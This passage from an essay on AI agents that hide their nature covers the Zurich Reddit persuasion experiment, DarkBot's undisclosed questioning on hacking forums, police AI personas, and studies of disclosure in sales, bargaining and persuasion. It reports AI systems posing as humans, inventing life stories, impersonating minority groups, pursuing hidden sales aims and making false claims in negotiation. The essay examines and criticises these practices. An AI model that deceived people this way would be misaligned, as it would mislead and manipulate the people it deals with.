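Moderators can let a researcher into the forum, but they can't consent on a member's behalf to a model inferring her ethnicity. A study like the Zurich one would therefore have needed both permission from the moderators and some form of consent from the posters it profiled.

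### Harm that individual consent misses

Even if every poster who received an AI reply had agreed to it in advance, thousands of others would still have read those replies without being asked. Sen and colleagues compare this with medical trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. A volunteer can accept the risk only for herself, so the researchers have to isolate her from people she might infect. Researchers who post AI replies in a public thread have no equivalent way to protect its other readers.

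Some of the harm also falls on groups rather than on any particular reader. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says the experiment also wronged the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated. An AI posing as a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter misinforms readers about what Black people think, even if the person it argues with has consented. Groups can object even if researchers never post anything. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper and apologised for distressing the community whose posts it had studied.

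The forum itself may also suffer. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he had joined the forum because it was a "safe human place" and that he now felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well.

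Another commenter on Retraction Watch's report replied that this trust was "misplaced to begin with". The members' distress did come from learning about the experiment, and other bots were probably there already. But by that reasoning, the researchers could have prevented the harm they caused by keeping the experiment secret, which works only until somebody finds out. The researchers also added to the number of bots that made trust misplaced. They contributed only 10 to 15 posts out of 7,000 a day, but every other team could reason the same way, and fifty such studies would change the forum.

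### Other ways to study the question

The simplest alternative was to ask the moderators. The forum has a list of studies it has helped with, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy" to provide data, especially to researchers who ask beforehand. Another Reddit forum, r/AskHistorians, has a written policy for researchers. But moderators will turn down some designs, including this one, and forums whose moderators agree may differ from those whose moderators refuse.

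Most researchers who study AI persuasion recruit consenting volunteers. All participants in the three large online experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave informed consent. Even research meant to mislead people can use consenting volunteers. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, did not hide the AI, and corrected the false claims before anyone who had heard them left. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) studied almost the same question as the original Zurich project. In one of his two experiments with recruited Americans, AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

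The Zurich researchers were right that such experiments have a weakness, because participants are given the task of sitting through a conversation they might have scrolled past in ordinary life.

A replica forum comes closer to ordinary life. The Notre Dame researchers ran one on their Mastodon server, where participants knew that some accounts were AI. But members of a forum that lasts a few days have no history with one another and little reason to care what anyone there thinks. OpenAI instead tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView. This deceives nobody, but the people who wrote the posts aren't there to say whether a reply changed their minds.

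The most promising alternative is general consent with later debriefing, in which people agree that a study may deceive them without learning how or when. The participants in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* came from Prolific, a recruitment site that asks users when they sign up whether they will accept deception, and about 87% say yes. Many had answered months earlier, so they were probably not thinking about it during the experiment. The researchers told participants about the deception afterwards. This method excludes the 13% who refuse, who may be the most suspicious people.

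Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 volunteers to different versions of a chatbot. The volunteers knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, one version slipped in arguments against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever an opportunity arose in conversation. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

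This result supports the Zurich researchers' complaint that ordinary experiments mislead, but here those experiments exaggerated the danger, and Velez and colleagues found this with participants who had consented. Their design had drawbacks, since four in ten users of the persuading version never saw the topic come up, and users of that version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The result doesn't refute the Zurich draft, because a passing remark from a chatbot is very different from a full reply to someone who has asked for an argument.

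A forum could adapt this design. Moderators could invite members to opt in to a period in which some replies to their posts might come from AI, mark those threads for other readers, and reveal at the end which replies were AI-written. Posters would be warier, which would probably lower the number of deltas. But they would be equally wary of human and AI replies, so researchers could still compare the two. The comparison would be fairer than the Zurich one if the researchers also banned invented life stories. This design could not measure how people respond when they suspect nothing. That is worth knowing, but the Zurich experiment measured it badly, and it is hard to see what the members got in return for being deceived.

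### Disclosed but not welcome

The forum's rule bans undisclosed AI, so a clearly labelled account might have complied with its wording but still been unwelcome. The moderators wrote that people don't come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on. Disclosure lets a community decide whether to allow an AI, and even an operator who has disclosed everything has to accept a refusal.

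An agent can also be welcome without a label on each post. Members who opt in to a study like the one above have agreed not to know which replies come from AI, so an unlabelled reply doesn't deceive them. Their agreement covers only that study and its duration, so it wouldn't extend to a marketing agent that joined the following week.

On the patients' forum, the drug maker should write to the moderators before its agent asks anything. They might allow one labelled thread about nausea, where each patient can decide whether to answer. Permission for the thread would not allow the company to build a file on each member from ten years of posts, because the moderators can't consent to that for them. If the moderators refuse the thread, labelling the agent's posts doesn't entitle it to ask anyway, but the company can recruit patients for a survey elsewhere. The moderators also couldn't make the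 invented recovery acceptable by agreeing to it, because it would still deceive the patients who read it.

The moderators' agreement is also worth less if the company pays for it. Patients' forums need money for servers, and a drug maker could easily offer some. If it does, the notice on the thread should mention the payment as well as the AI, so that members can judge why the moderators agreed.

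## Undercover agents with a public purpose: audits, security research and policing

A landlord who turns away Black tenants is unlikely to do it in front of a known inspector. If everyone who contacted him had to disclose who they were and what they wanted, he could probably avoid being caught. This is the best argument against a universal duty to disclose, because the inspector's concealment benefits would-be tenants rather than the inspector. Many people accept several kinds of covert work for this reason, though some remain disputed.

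### Audits, mystery shoppers and reporters

In a discrimination audit, researchers send out matched fictitious applications that differ only in the characteristic they want to test. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They assigned typically white or typically Black names at random, and the CVs with white names received about 50% more calls from employers. They probably could not have learned this openly, because employers who knew about the test would have taken care to treat applicants equally, and a real applicant who gets no call never finds out how the employer treated an equally qualified rival.

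Defenders of audits point out that a job advertisement invites strangers to apply, and that researchers ask employers only for what they would give any applicant. The law already forbids the conduct the researchers are looking for. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over being falsely told that no flats were available, even though she had never meant to rent one.

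An audit also deceives employers who don't discriminate, so the guilt of some employers can't fully justify it. Part of the justification is that an innocent employer loses only a few minutes and reveals nothing private. But the harm grows with the number of applications. An AI agent could send five million CVs almost as easily as five thousand, and employers would then overlook real applicants among the fake ones.

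Mystery shoppers pose as customers to check how a business treats people. The business usually hires them itself, and industry codes generally expect it to tell staff that such visits happen, though staff don't know which customer is the shopper. Regulators also send shoppers to firms that haven't agreed to it. In 2012 the UK's Financial Services Authority made 231 such visits to six banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable investment advice in 11% of them, and in another 15% they didn't ask enough questions to know what was suitable. The defence is that a firm accepts inspection in return for its licence to advise the public.

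Undercover reporters go further, since they may work beside people for months and win their trust. Under the code of the US Society of Professional Journalists, reporters should avoid such methods unless open ones "will not yield information vital to the public". Defenders of undercover reporting add that reporters publish under their own names, so the people they expose can reply or sue. Journalists still disagree about the practice. In 1977 the *Chicago Sun-Times* bought a bar and recorded city inspectors taking bribes there, but the series did not win a Pulitzer Prize because some members of the prize board objected to the deception.

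An auditor or mystery shopper mostly observes how someone treats any member of the public. An undercover reporter may also get people to confide in her, which requires a stronger justification because they reveal things they would not have told a stranger.

### What DarkBot did

Bossi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano built DarkBot, an agent that questions people on hacking forums and tries to get them to confide in it. In their study, published in August 2026, it posted 213 messages in 104 live conversations without disclosing that it was an AI. Of these conversations, 57 were on Dread, a dark web forum, and 33 were on BlackHatWorld, which anyone can reach with an ordinary browser. Members answered it in two-thirds of the BlackHatWorld threads and 28% of the Dread threads.

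Some of the answers were valuable. One person described the structure of a stolen database and confirmed that they still had access to it, neither of which was public. Another was testing a method of getting past security software only a month after the method was published. A third explained how they used Google's Gemini to create GitHub accounts in bulk, and the researchers reported this to both companies.

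The team also ran a controlled experiment, publishing each of 20 opening posts on both Dread and BlackHatWorld. DarkBot joined only one copy of each thread, on Dread for half of the topics and on BlackHatWorld for the other half. The researchers counted the items of threat intelligence, such as technical traces of an attack, that members mentioned over the next seven days. Threads with DarkBot had on average 3.85 more items than their matched copies (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38). The published totals, 223 items against 154, give a difference of 3.45 per pair, so one of these figures is probably wrong. On either figure the effect is positive but uncertain, and the threads without DarkBot still produced more than two-thirds as many items.

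### The researchers' justification

Before the study began, privacy officers reviewed it, and the university's ethics committee then approved it after a hearing with the team. This process was more thorough than the one the Zurich researchers went through.

Bossi and colleagues argue that asking for consent was impractical and would have ruined the study, because it was partly meant to test whether the agent could pass for human. They describe the deception as limited. DarkBot worked only on open forums, where people expect to talk to strangers under pseudonyms. It asked clarifying questions, did not impersonate any real person and was not allowed to help with crimes. It avoided topics such as health, drugs and violence, and ended a conversation if anyone suspected it of being automated. The researchers watched the live conversations, replaced usernames with codes and published a general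 privacy notice on the university's website.

These are serious safeguards, but the argument about consent is partly circular. Testing whether an agent can deceive people always requires deceiving someone, so this aim can't by itself justify deceiving these particular people. Gathering threat intelligence is a better reason, but the experiment compared DarkBot with having no questioner at all, so it doesn't show how much the concealment helped. A labelled agent might have done nearly as well with people who enjoy explaining their methods, though it probably would have learned nothing from the person with the stolen database.

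The team also appeals to guidelines for observational research in public spaces and says that the study does not attempt to contact individual users. That is hard to accept because DarkBot replied to people and asked follow-up questions, which is elicitation. Few members of a hacking forum are likely to see a privacy notice on an Italian university's website.

DarkBot did not chat privately, but the researchers later read the private messages its accounts received. Members had written these to someone they took for a peer, and some contained personal contact details. The researchers also released links to public threads from the evaluation, which weakens the protection from replacing usernames, since anyone who follows a link may be able to see the original names.

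### Whether members of hacking forums have weaker claims

Someone who holds a stolen database has weak grounds for complaint if a stranger tricks him into admitting it. He has no right to keep the theft secret, and the people whose data he took have a strong interest in finding out. To that extent, members of such forums have a weaker claim not to be deceived than patients comparing side effects.

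But that argument applies only to the thief, not to other people on the forum. On the open web, DarkBot's conversations centred on search-engine optimisation, services and technical advice. Someone who wants a website to rank higher may be a nuisance, but he hasn't given up his claim to honest treatment. DarkBot's filters selected threads by topic before anyone knew whether the people in them had done anything wrong. Even the thief loses only his claim to hide the theft. An investigator who learned that he was ill would have no more right to that information than to anyone else's medical information.

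How the study treated people who turned out to be innocent therefore matters most, as it does in an audit. They lost a few minutes answering technical questions, and the topic limits kept the agent away from most subjects that could hurt them. This trade-off seems defensible for a small study, but less so for a permanent system. Bossi and colleagues' plans for future work include moving conversations to private channels and finding hidden communities automatically. Either change would remove a limit that their ethical case depends on, so a committee would have to judge the case again.

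### AI personas for police

The American company Massive Blue sells police Overwatch, which runs the AI personas that border-area departments bought. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, which draws on documents that 404 Media obtained, Overwatch first scans social media and other channels for possible suspects and then talks to them in character. One persona is Jason, a shy 14-year-old whose family comes from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, with Yemeni parents. The intended targets include traffickers, "college protestors" and "radicalized political activists".

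Pinal County in Arizona spent several hundred thousand dollars on the product. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online* describes the county's package as covering up to 50 personas and round-the-clock monitoring. After six months, the sheriff's office had made no arrests using the personas, though it was following a lead in an arson case. This gives the public no evidence that the personas work, but it doesn't prove they are useless, since investigations can take longer than six months. In August 2026, a firm was still offering such personas to departments across the country, according to WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*.

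Oversight in Pinal County was weak. When Kevin Cavanaugh, one of the elected supervisors who control the county's budget, asked how the program worked, the chief deputy declined to go into detail, citing trade secrets and the risk of warning criminals. The journalist Jason Koebler requested the county's usage policies, privacy assessments and case reports, among other records. The correspondence in Koebler's *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released mostly emails. He appealed because the company's presentations and some attachments were missing. The county asked him to identify what it had left out, and closed the request when it received no answer.

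Massive Blue's co-founder, Mike McGraw, says the aim is to catch traffickers and help victims who would otherwise stay trapped, and that revealing how the product works could endanger both investigations and victims. Catching traffickers and helping victims are good reasons for police to go undercover. People who exploit children online hide it from police, but human officers who pose as children do catch them. A UK government announcement, *Record funding to tackle grooming gangs and child sex abuse*, credits the country's undercover online network with 1,797 arrests in the year from April 2024 and with helping to safeguard 1,748 children.

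Critics come from both left and right. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans* objects that police can use the personas to talk to suspects without a warrant. That is true, but human officers in the US generally don't need one either. Criminal Legal News raises harder problems. A persona might push a vulnerable person towards self-harm, or draw in a trafficking victim instead of a trafficker. A defendant may be unable to challenge the evidence if detectives can leave out parts of a conversation or hide that an AI produced a lead.

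Entrapment is also a greater worry with AI agents than with human officers. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction because the government had not shown that he was inclined to commit the crime before its agents contacted him. They had spent 26 months writing to him through invented organisations and a fake pen pal before he ordered illegal material. Few suspects get that treatment because two years of letters take a lot of staff time, but an AI persona could keep up such a correspondence with thousands of people.

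AI can also assist an undercover officer without talking to anyone. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a Michigan investigation in which an officer used an AI-generated picture on a dating profile for "Caleb" but wrote the messages personally. According to the officer's affidavit, a man contacted the profile first, learned that Caleb was 15, kept sending sexual messages and drove to meet him. Police arrested the man when he arrived. He had a clear chance to stop once he learned Caleb's age, and an identifiable officer can answer for every message in court. Overwatch's personas may operate under similar rules, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

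### What justified covert work has in common

Denzin defended covert research and required little more of it than a scientific purpose and no unnecessary harm. The American conditions for waiving consent are stricter. The accepted practices suggest five conditions, which matter for somewhat different reasons when the observer is an AI agent.

**The work has a serious purpose.** Audits look for illegal discrimination, and DarkBot looked for signs of data breaches and new attacks. In the UK, undercover online officers pursue people who want to sexually exploit children, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). All of this work is aimed at specific harms. But a "college protestor" may have done nothing illegal, so a persona built to meet protesters fails this condition unless police suspect a particular crime. Police used similar personas before AI. The Marshall Project's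 *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that Memphis police used a Facebook account for a fictional protester called "Bob Smith" to connect with activists. In 2018 a federal judge found that the department had broken a court order against political surveillance.

**No open method would work.** An audit meets this condition easily, because disclosure would change the behaviour it measures. Police posing as children usually meet it too. DarkBot met it for some of the information it collected, but the researchers didn't test an open alternative. Protesters generally want publicity, so an officer who needs to know the route of a march can ask the organisers.

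**The scope is limited.** An audit takes a few minutes of each employer's time, and DarkBot was barred from some topics and ran only briefly. Even when nobody sets a limit, human investigators can do only so much because they need salaries and sleep. An AI agent needs neither, so a search for traffickers that uses fifty personas around the clock could reach half the people in a county. The permission to use an agent should therefore state how many people it may approach, what it may ask and when it must stop.

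**Someone outside the team authorises it.** A researcher or detective who has already decided that deception is necessary is badly placed to check that decision. For Bossi and colleagues, this was an ethics committee. IPCO's *The Powers* describes an "enhanced authorisation and oversight regime" for British undercover officers. The UK tightened its rules in 2013, after it emerged that officers who infiltrated political groups had deceived women into long relationships. Local councils there need a magistrate's approval before they use covert sources, according to a training presentation by David Armstrong.

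Those British rules may not fit an AI agent well. The *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* defines a covert source as "a person" who forms or maintains a relationship for a covert purpose. An AI persona that generates its own conversation isn't a person, so a police force could argue that the rules don't apply to it. The better reading is that the officer who deploys the persona forms the relationship through it. It would be odd if replacing a trained officer with software reduced supervision, and Parliament could settle the matter with one sentence of legislation.

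**The people responsible for undercover work answer for it afterwards.** Audit researchers publish their methods, reporters sign their stories and detectives testify. Massive Blue has a strong argument for keeping live investigations secret, but that argument gives little reason to hide the rules that govern them. The UK publishes its *Covert human intelligence sources revised code of practice*, and its undercover network still makes arrests. An American sheriff could publish which offences justify a persona, who approves it and how many people it has approached, without naming any persona. Police should also keep complete logs and give them to the defence if a case reaches court.

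Undercover reporters rarely have outside authorisation, and people accept this partly because the reporters are so exposed afterwards. Accepting the same arrangement for AI agents is riskier, because one bad instruction can affect thousands of people before anyone reviews it. A modest job audit meets this section's conditions. DarkBot meets the conditions for purpose and authorisation and does fairly well on scope, but its case for having no alternative is incomplete and its notice to members was weak. Police personas that pose as children could meet the conditions under published rules and close supervision. Overwatch, as Pinal County used it, has not been shown to meet the last three conditions, and its protester personas fail the first two.

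EU law exempts some police systems from the duty to disclose that they are AI, but a police operation that uses an exempt system may still be unjustified.

### A regulator's agent on the patients' forum

Suppose a medicines regulator suspects that the drug maker's agent wrote the story about the patient whose nausea passed. It considers sending its own agent to the forum, disguised as a patient, to question the account. The purpose is serious, because an invented recovery may persuade people to keep taking a tablet. The suspected wrongdoer is also a powerful company rather than a patient.

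The regulator would need to try open methods first. It may be able to demand records from the company, or ask the moderators in confidence when the account was created and how it behaves. If it only wants to know how often the tablet causes nausea, it can ask patients under its own name, so it has no reason to use a disguise. Concealment becomes reasonable if the company might destroy the evidence and the records can't show who wrote the posts.

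A state has already tested a company with a false account. In 2024, according to Cole, investigators in New Mexico set up a Snapchat account with AI-generated images of a child. The state then sued the company, alleging that the app had recommended the account to dangerous users. Like an audit, the test examined how the company's own system behaved. The regulator's agent should likewise question only the account it suspects. It could send that account a private message asking when it started taking the tablet and what happened next. If it asked in an open thread, real patients would answer, and the regulator would draw out medical details from people it had no reason to investigate.

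The suspected account might also belong to a real patient, so the agent should ask only about what the post has already made relevant, and the regulator should delete the answers if the suspicion proves wrong. The agent should not tell a story of its own recovery or vote on posts, because other members would rely on those. If the person behind the account asks whether they are talking to an AI, the agent can end the conversation, as DarkBot was designed to do, rather than claim to be human.

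A magistrate or similar outsider should approve the plan, with a limit on the accounts the agent may contact and an end date. Hiring a contractor shouldn't change this. Folkestone & Hythe District Council's *Councils surveillance powers* explains that the UK's Human Rights Act binds both the council and agencies working for it. After the investigation, the regulator should tell the person behind the account and the forum's members what its agent did, even if it found nothing.

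The drug maker could not use this justification by saying that its agent also looks for side effects, because the company can ask about them openly and nobody outside it has approved the agent's disguise.

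## What disclosure changes in sales, bargaining and persuasion

Companies that sell through AI agents have a reason to object to disclosure, since customers may buy less once they know they are talking to software. Researchers have measured this loss since 2019. They have also tested whether people bargain differently with a counterpart they believe to be an AI, and whether an AI's arguments are less convincing when they are labeled as coming from an AI. Disclosure had a large effect in some of these experiments and almost none in others.

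### Two experiments from 2019

The two best-known results predate the models behind today's agents. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call about loan renewals from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. Customers thought the disclosed bot knew less and had less empathy. The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the bot disclosed later in the call.

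These customers had not asked for a call, and those told at the start that the caller was a machine could hang up. The figure may therefore reflect impatience with automated sales calls as much as any view about buying from an AI.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that bots got more cooperation than humans did, but only if participants didn't know they were playing a bot. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. Their partner was a human or a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied. According to *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the bot played 50 rounds against at least 150 people in each condition. Participants who knew they were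 playing a bot stayed wary, however cooperatively it played. In a further experiment, telling players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human had no effect.

The game is better evidence than the sales calls that disclosure can hurt both sides. A lender loses when a customer declines a loan, but the customer may be better off without it. In the game, the bot's strategy was good for both players, so people who refused to cooperate with it also earned fewer points themselves.

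### Sellers and bargainers with an AI label in 2026

A field trial suggests that an AI seller can now disclose that it is an AI and still do well. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, his own company's sales agent, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites between May and September 2026. The chat window displayed the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who wrote to Javo bought, booked or became a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to the staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with the staff.

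The trial doesn't rule out that disclosure drives some customers away, because no version of Javo hid that it was an AI. The percentages also leave out visitors who never wrote a message, and the word "AI" may have put some of them off. Javo's visitors had come to a shop's website, whereas Luo and colleagues' customers had answered the phone. Still, if an openly artificial seller does as well as the staff, a business will find it hard to argue that it has to hide its AI to make sales.

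In bargaining, an AI label still clearly reduces a player's earnings. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a three-player game in which any two players could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing. Each player's screen labelled the other two as human or AI, but humans made every decision, whatever the label. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (£0.725 against £0.879).

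Other players left AI-labelled players out of some deals, but worse terms account for 71% of the gap between AI-labelled and human-labelled players. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. The gap persisted when all three players accepted the deal, and it showed little sign of closing over ten rounds with the same partners.

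Some groups read that the AI was acting on its own, and others read that it was acting for a human. Earlier research had suggested that people treat an AI better if they know a person will receive its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues found no clear difference between the two cases, though they couldn't rule out a modest one. The gap was £0.160 per round for independent AI and £0.148 for AI acting for someone. A person who sends an agent to bargain for her may therefore get less because the other side doesn't like dealing with AI.

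### Labels on persuasive messages

Early research on labels and persuasion gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that came from a human authority. But disclosure made very little difference when the AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality.

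Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, since people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then showed them an argument for it by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing.

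Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how much their support changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, which could easily be chance, and the difference between the AI label and no label was practically zero.

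The messages were logical and cited evidence, and participants had no strong prior views about the policies. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal. This fits the distinction between argument and testimony, since only testimony depends on who is speaking.

A label that reveals the seller's aim may not weaken persuasion much either. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from an online catalogue, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Among participants who were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" beside them, 55.5% still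 chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

The warning and labels raised participants' accuracy in identifying the promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%, on the researchers' measure. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and asked again whether they would rather have their book or a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, even among people who had seen the labels all along.

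Salvi and colleagues also told one version of the chatbot to hide its aim. This version was harder to detect but sold less, with 40.7% of participants choosing a sponsored book. The chatbot that promoted books under a clear label therefore did better than the one that hid its aim, which is evidence against the claim that persuasion depends on secrecy.

### Whether lost gains excuse concealment

The efficiency argument for concealment is that an operator may hide an agent's nature if disclosure would leave both sides worse off. This is more serious than the usual commercial excuse, because the deceived person also gains. *Human-machine interactions* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the prisoner's dilemma study, reports the researchers' view that society will have to work out which interactions need transparency and in which ones efficiency matters most.

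An operator who hides an AI agent among people who expect humans decides for them that they will deal with software without knowing it. A defender of concealment could compare this to the blind auditions some orchestras hold, where musicians play behind a screen so that the judges' prejudices can't affect the result. Hiding a competent bot's nature could likewise protect it from prejudice, but the judges at an audition know about the screen and have agreed to it. People could agree to a similar arrangement with AI, such as a marketplace where every user knows that any buyer may be software.

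The benefits are also less certain than they look. The prisoner's dilemma measures only points, so it gives no weight to a player's wish to cooperate with a person. Outside a laboratory, the operator usually decides whether the other side has gained, and the operator is often the seller. The chatbot in the 2019 calls sold more loans when it concealed that it was a chatbot, but the sales don't show whether the borrowers should have renewed.

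Concealment also does the harm that Dennett feared from counterfeit people. If thousands of operators hide their bots, people will treat each other as warily as they now treat bots.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, whom Nature Middle East (2019) quotes on the study, favours a right to know in most situations, or at least when an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. The broader right seems better, since the narrower one again requires the operator to judge which interactions are harmless. The disadvantages of disclosure may also shrink as people get used to AI. Luo and colleagues' finding about experienced customers and Javo's trial both suggest this, but the bargaining results from 2026 don't.

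As a compromise, a sales agent could talk to a customer for ten minutes and disclose that it is an AI just before she pays. This is better than never telling her, because she can still refuse, but it works for the seller partly because she has already spent the time and may have come to like the caller. A seller who delays disclosure for that reason is still relying on her mistaken belief that she was talking to a person.

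The bargaining experiment raises an objection about fairness rather than efficiency. The players divided a fixed number of points, so most of the points one player lost because of the AI label went to the others. A person who hides that her agent is an AI in such a game avoids a penalty unrelated to how she plays. Job applicants with typically Black names also get worse treatment for no good reason, and few people think they should have to tell employers their race.

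An employer isn't entitled to treat applicants differently because of their race, but someone might reasonably offer an AI different terms because it can bargain with thousands of people at once, remember what each of them accepted and wait indefinitely. Those abilities can't explain the result when every "AI" was a human, though. The cases also differ because people can stop using an agent and bargain for themselves. Anyone who struggles to do that can have an AI draft messages, then check them and send them as their own without a label. But a rule that makes people identify their agents will cost some of them money, and its supporters should admit this.

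### What a label is for if it doesn't weaken persuasion

Policymakers often propose labels as a defence against manipulation. The experiments by Gallegos, Salvi and their colleagues suggest that labels are a weak defence, since people who knew about the AI or the sponsorship were persuaded nearly as much as people who didn't. But disclosure can also respect people's choice about whom they deal with, even if it protects nobody from harm.

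Disclosure probably has its largest effects where people can still decide whether to deal with the AI at all. The customers in the 2019 sales calls could leave, and a great many did. Most participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment learned who had supposedly written the message and then judged the argument on its merits. The experiment couldn't show whether they would have preferred another author, because the survey gave them no other message to choose. Similarly, a patient who learns that a trainee will do her operation may go ahead anyway, but telling her still matters because she might have refused and the decision was hers.

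If a label is meant to respect people's choice, the useful questions are whether they notice it, understand it and can go elsewhere. A label does well by that standard when 95% of readers believe it, even if none of them changes their opinion. Even a clear label on a bank's chatbot gives customers very little if they have no alternative to that chatbot.

A label alone isn't enough to prevent harm. A company that labels its sponsored products is being honest with its customers, but if it pushes those products on most of them, it may still sell them things they don't need. Rules against this would have to limit what the agent does, for example by barring an adviser from taking payment for its recommendations.

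Software that looks for manipulative language is not yet a good substitute for knowing the adviser's aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as promoting spending or gathering personal data. Existing automated tests for manipulative tactics didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed. A forum that scanned an agent's posts for manipulative language could therefore miss the posts that influence members most.

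### What bargainers owe each other

People who bargain at arm's length owe each other less disclosure than friends or members of a patients' forum do. A buyer needn't reveal the most she would pay, and a seller needn't mention that he has to sell by Friday. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court considered a merchant who had learned early that a war was over and bought tobacco before the price rose. It held that he had no duty to share the news, though neither party may say or do anything to trick the other. The usual justification is that both sides know they are opponents and can protect themselves by asking questions or walking away.

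Many people also tolerate some bluffing. "That's my final offer" is usually a bluff, and the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers don't normally count a claim about what a client would accept as a statement of material fact. But falsely saying that a car has never crashed, or that another buyer has offered £9,000, is a lie about a fact that the listener may well rely on.

The same limits apply when an AI agent does the bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated AI buyers that had information about their own situation that the seller lacked. On average, the buyers pretended to be in the opposite situation in between 1.4% and 4.0% of their messages, depending on which situation they were in. The study also counts false claims about constraints and "final" offers that the buyer privately meant to improve. A few percent is low for one negotiation, but an operator whose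 agent sends a million messages should expect tens of thousands of false ones. The operator is as responsible for those as for false statements by a salesman.

Bargainers are allowed to keep so much to themselves that it isn't obvious why an agent should have to disclose that it is an AI. In a simple exchange, it may not matter much. Someone selling a used bicycle at a fixed price cares whether the money arrives, so an AI buyer with a valid payment is as good as any other. It matters more when the seller responds to the buyer as a person, for example by lowering the price for a student who says she is short of money. An agent that tells this story when it isn't buying for such a student commits a small fraud.

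The operator's identity usually matters more, because it shows who will profit, who will pay and whom to sue if the goods never arrive. When a human agent makes a contract for a client she doesn't name, the law generally holds her to the contract herself, so the other side has somebody to pursue. An AI agent has no assets or legal personality, so if the operator is hidden, the other side may have nobody to pursue.

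It also helps to know what authority the agent has. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) described a human or robot salesman who offered a $31,500 car for either $29,900 or $5,000, and who either set his own prices or had to clear them with a manager. As the title indicates, people suspect more hidden costs behind a very generous offer when the seller acts autonomously. The suspicion is sensible, since a dealership might refuse to honour a price that its software set on its own. A buyer has good reason to trust an offer from an agent that names its operator and can show that it has authority to agree a price.

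Bargainers don't always have to name their clients. In the 1960s Disney bought land in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, because the owners would have raised their prices for Disney. Many people regard this as shrewd rather than dishonest. An AI buyer could reasonably keep its client's name private while bargaining if a marketplace or broker knew who the client was and could enforce the deal. An agent has a much stronger duty to name its operator when it seems independent, as an adviser, reviewer or fellow customer would, because people are then less wary of it than they would be of a seller.

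### Covert promotion on Reddit

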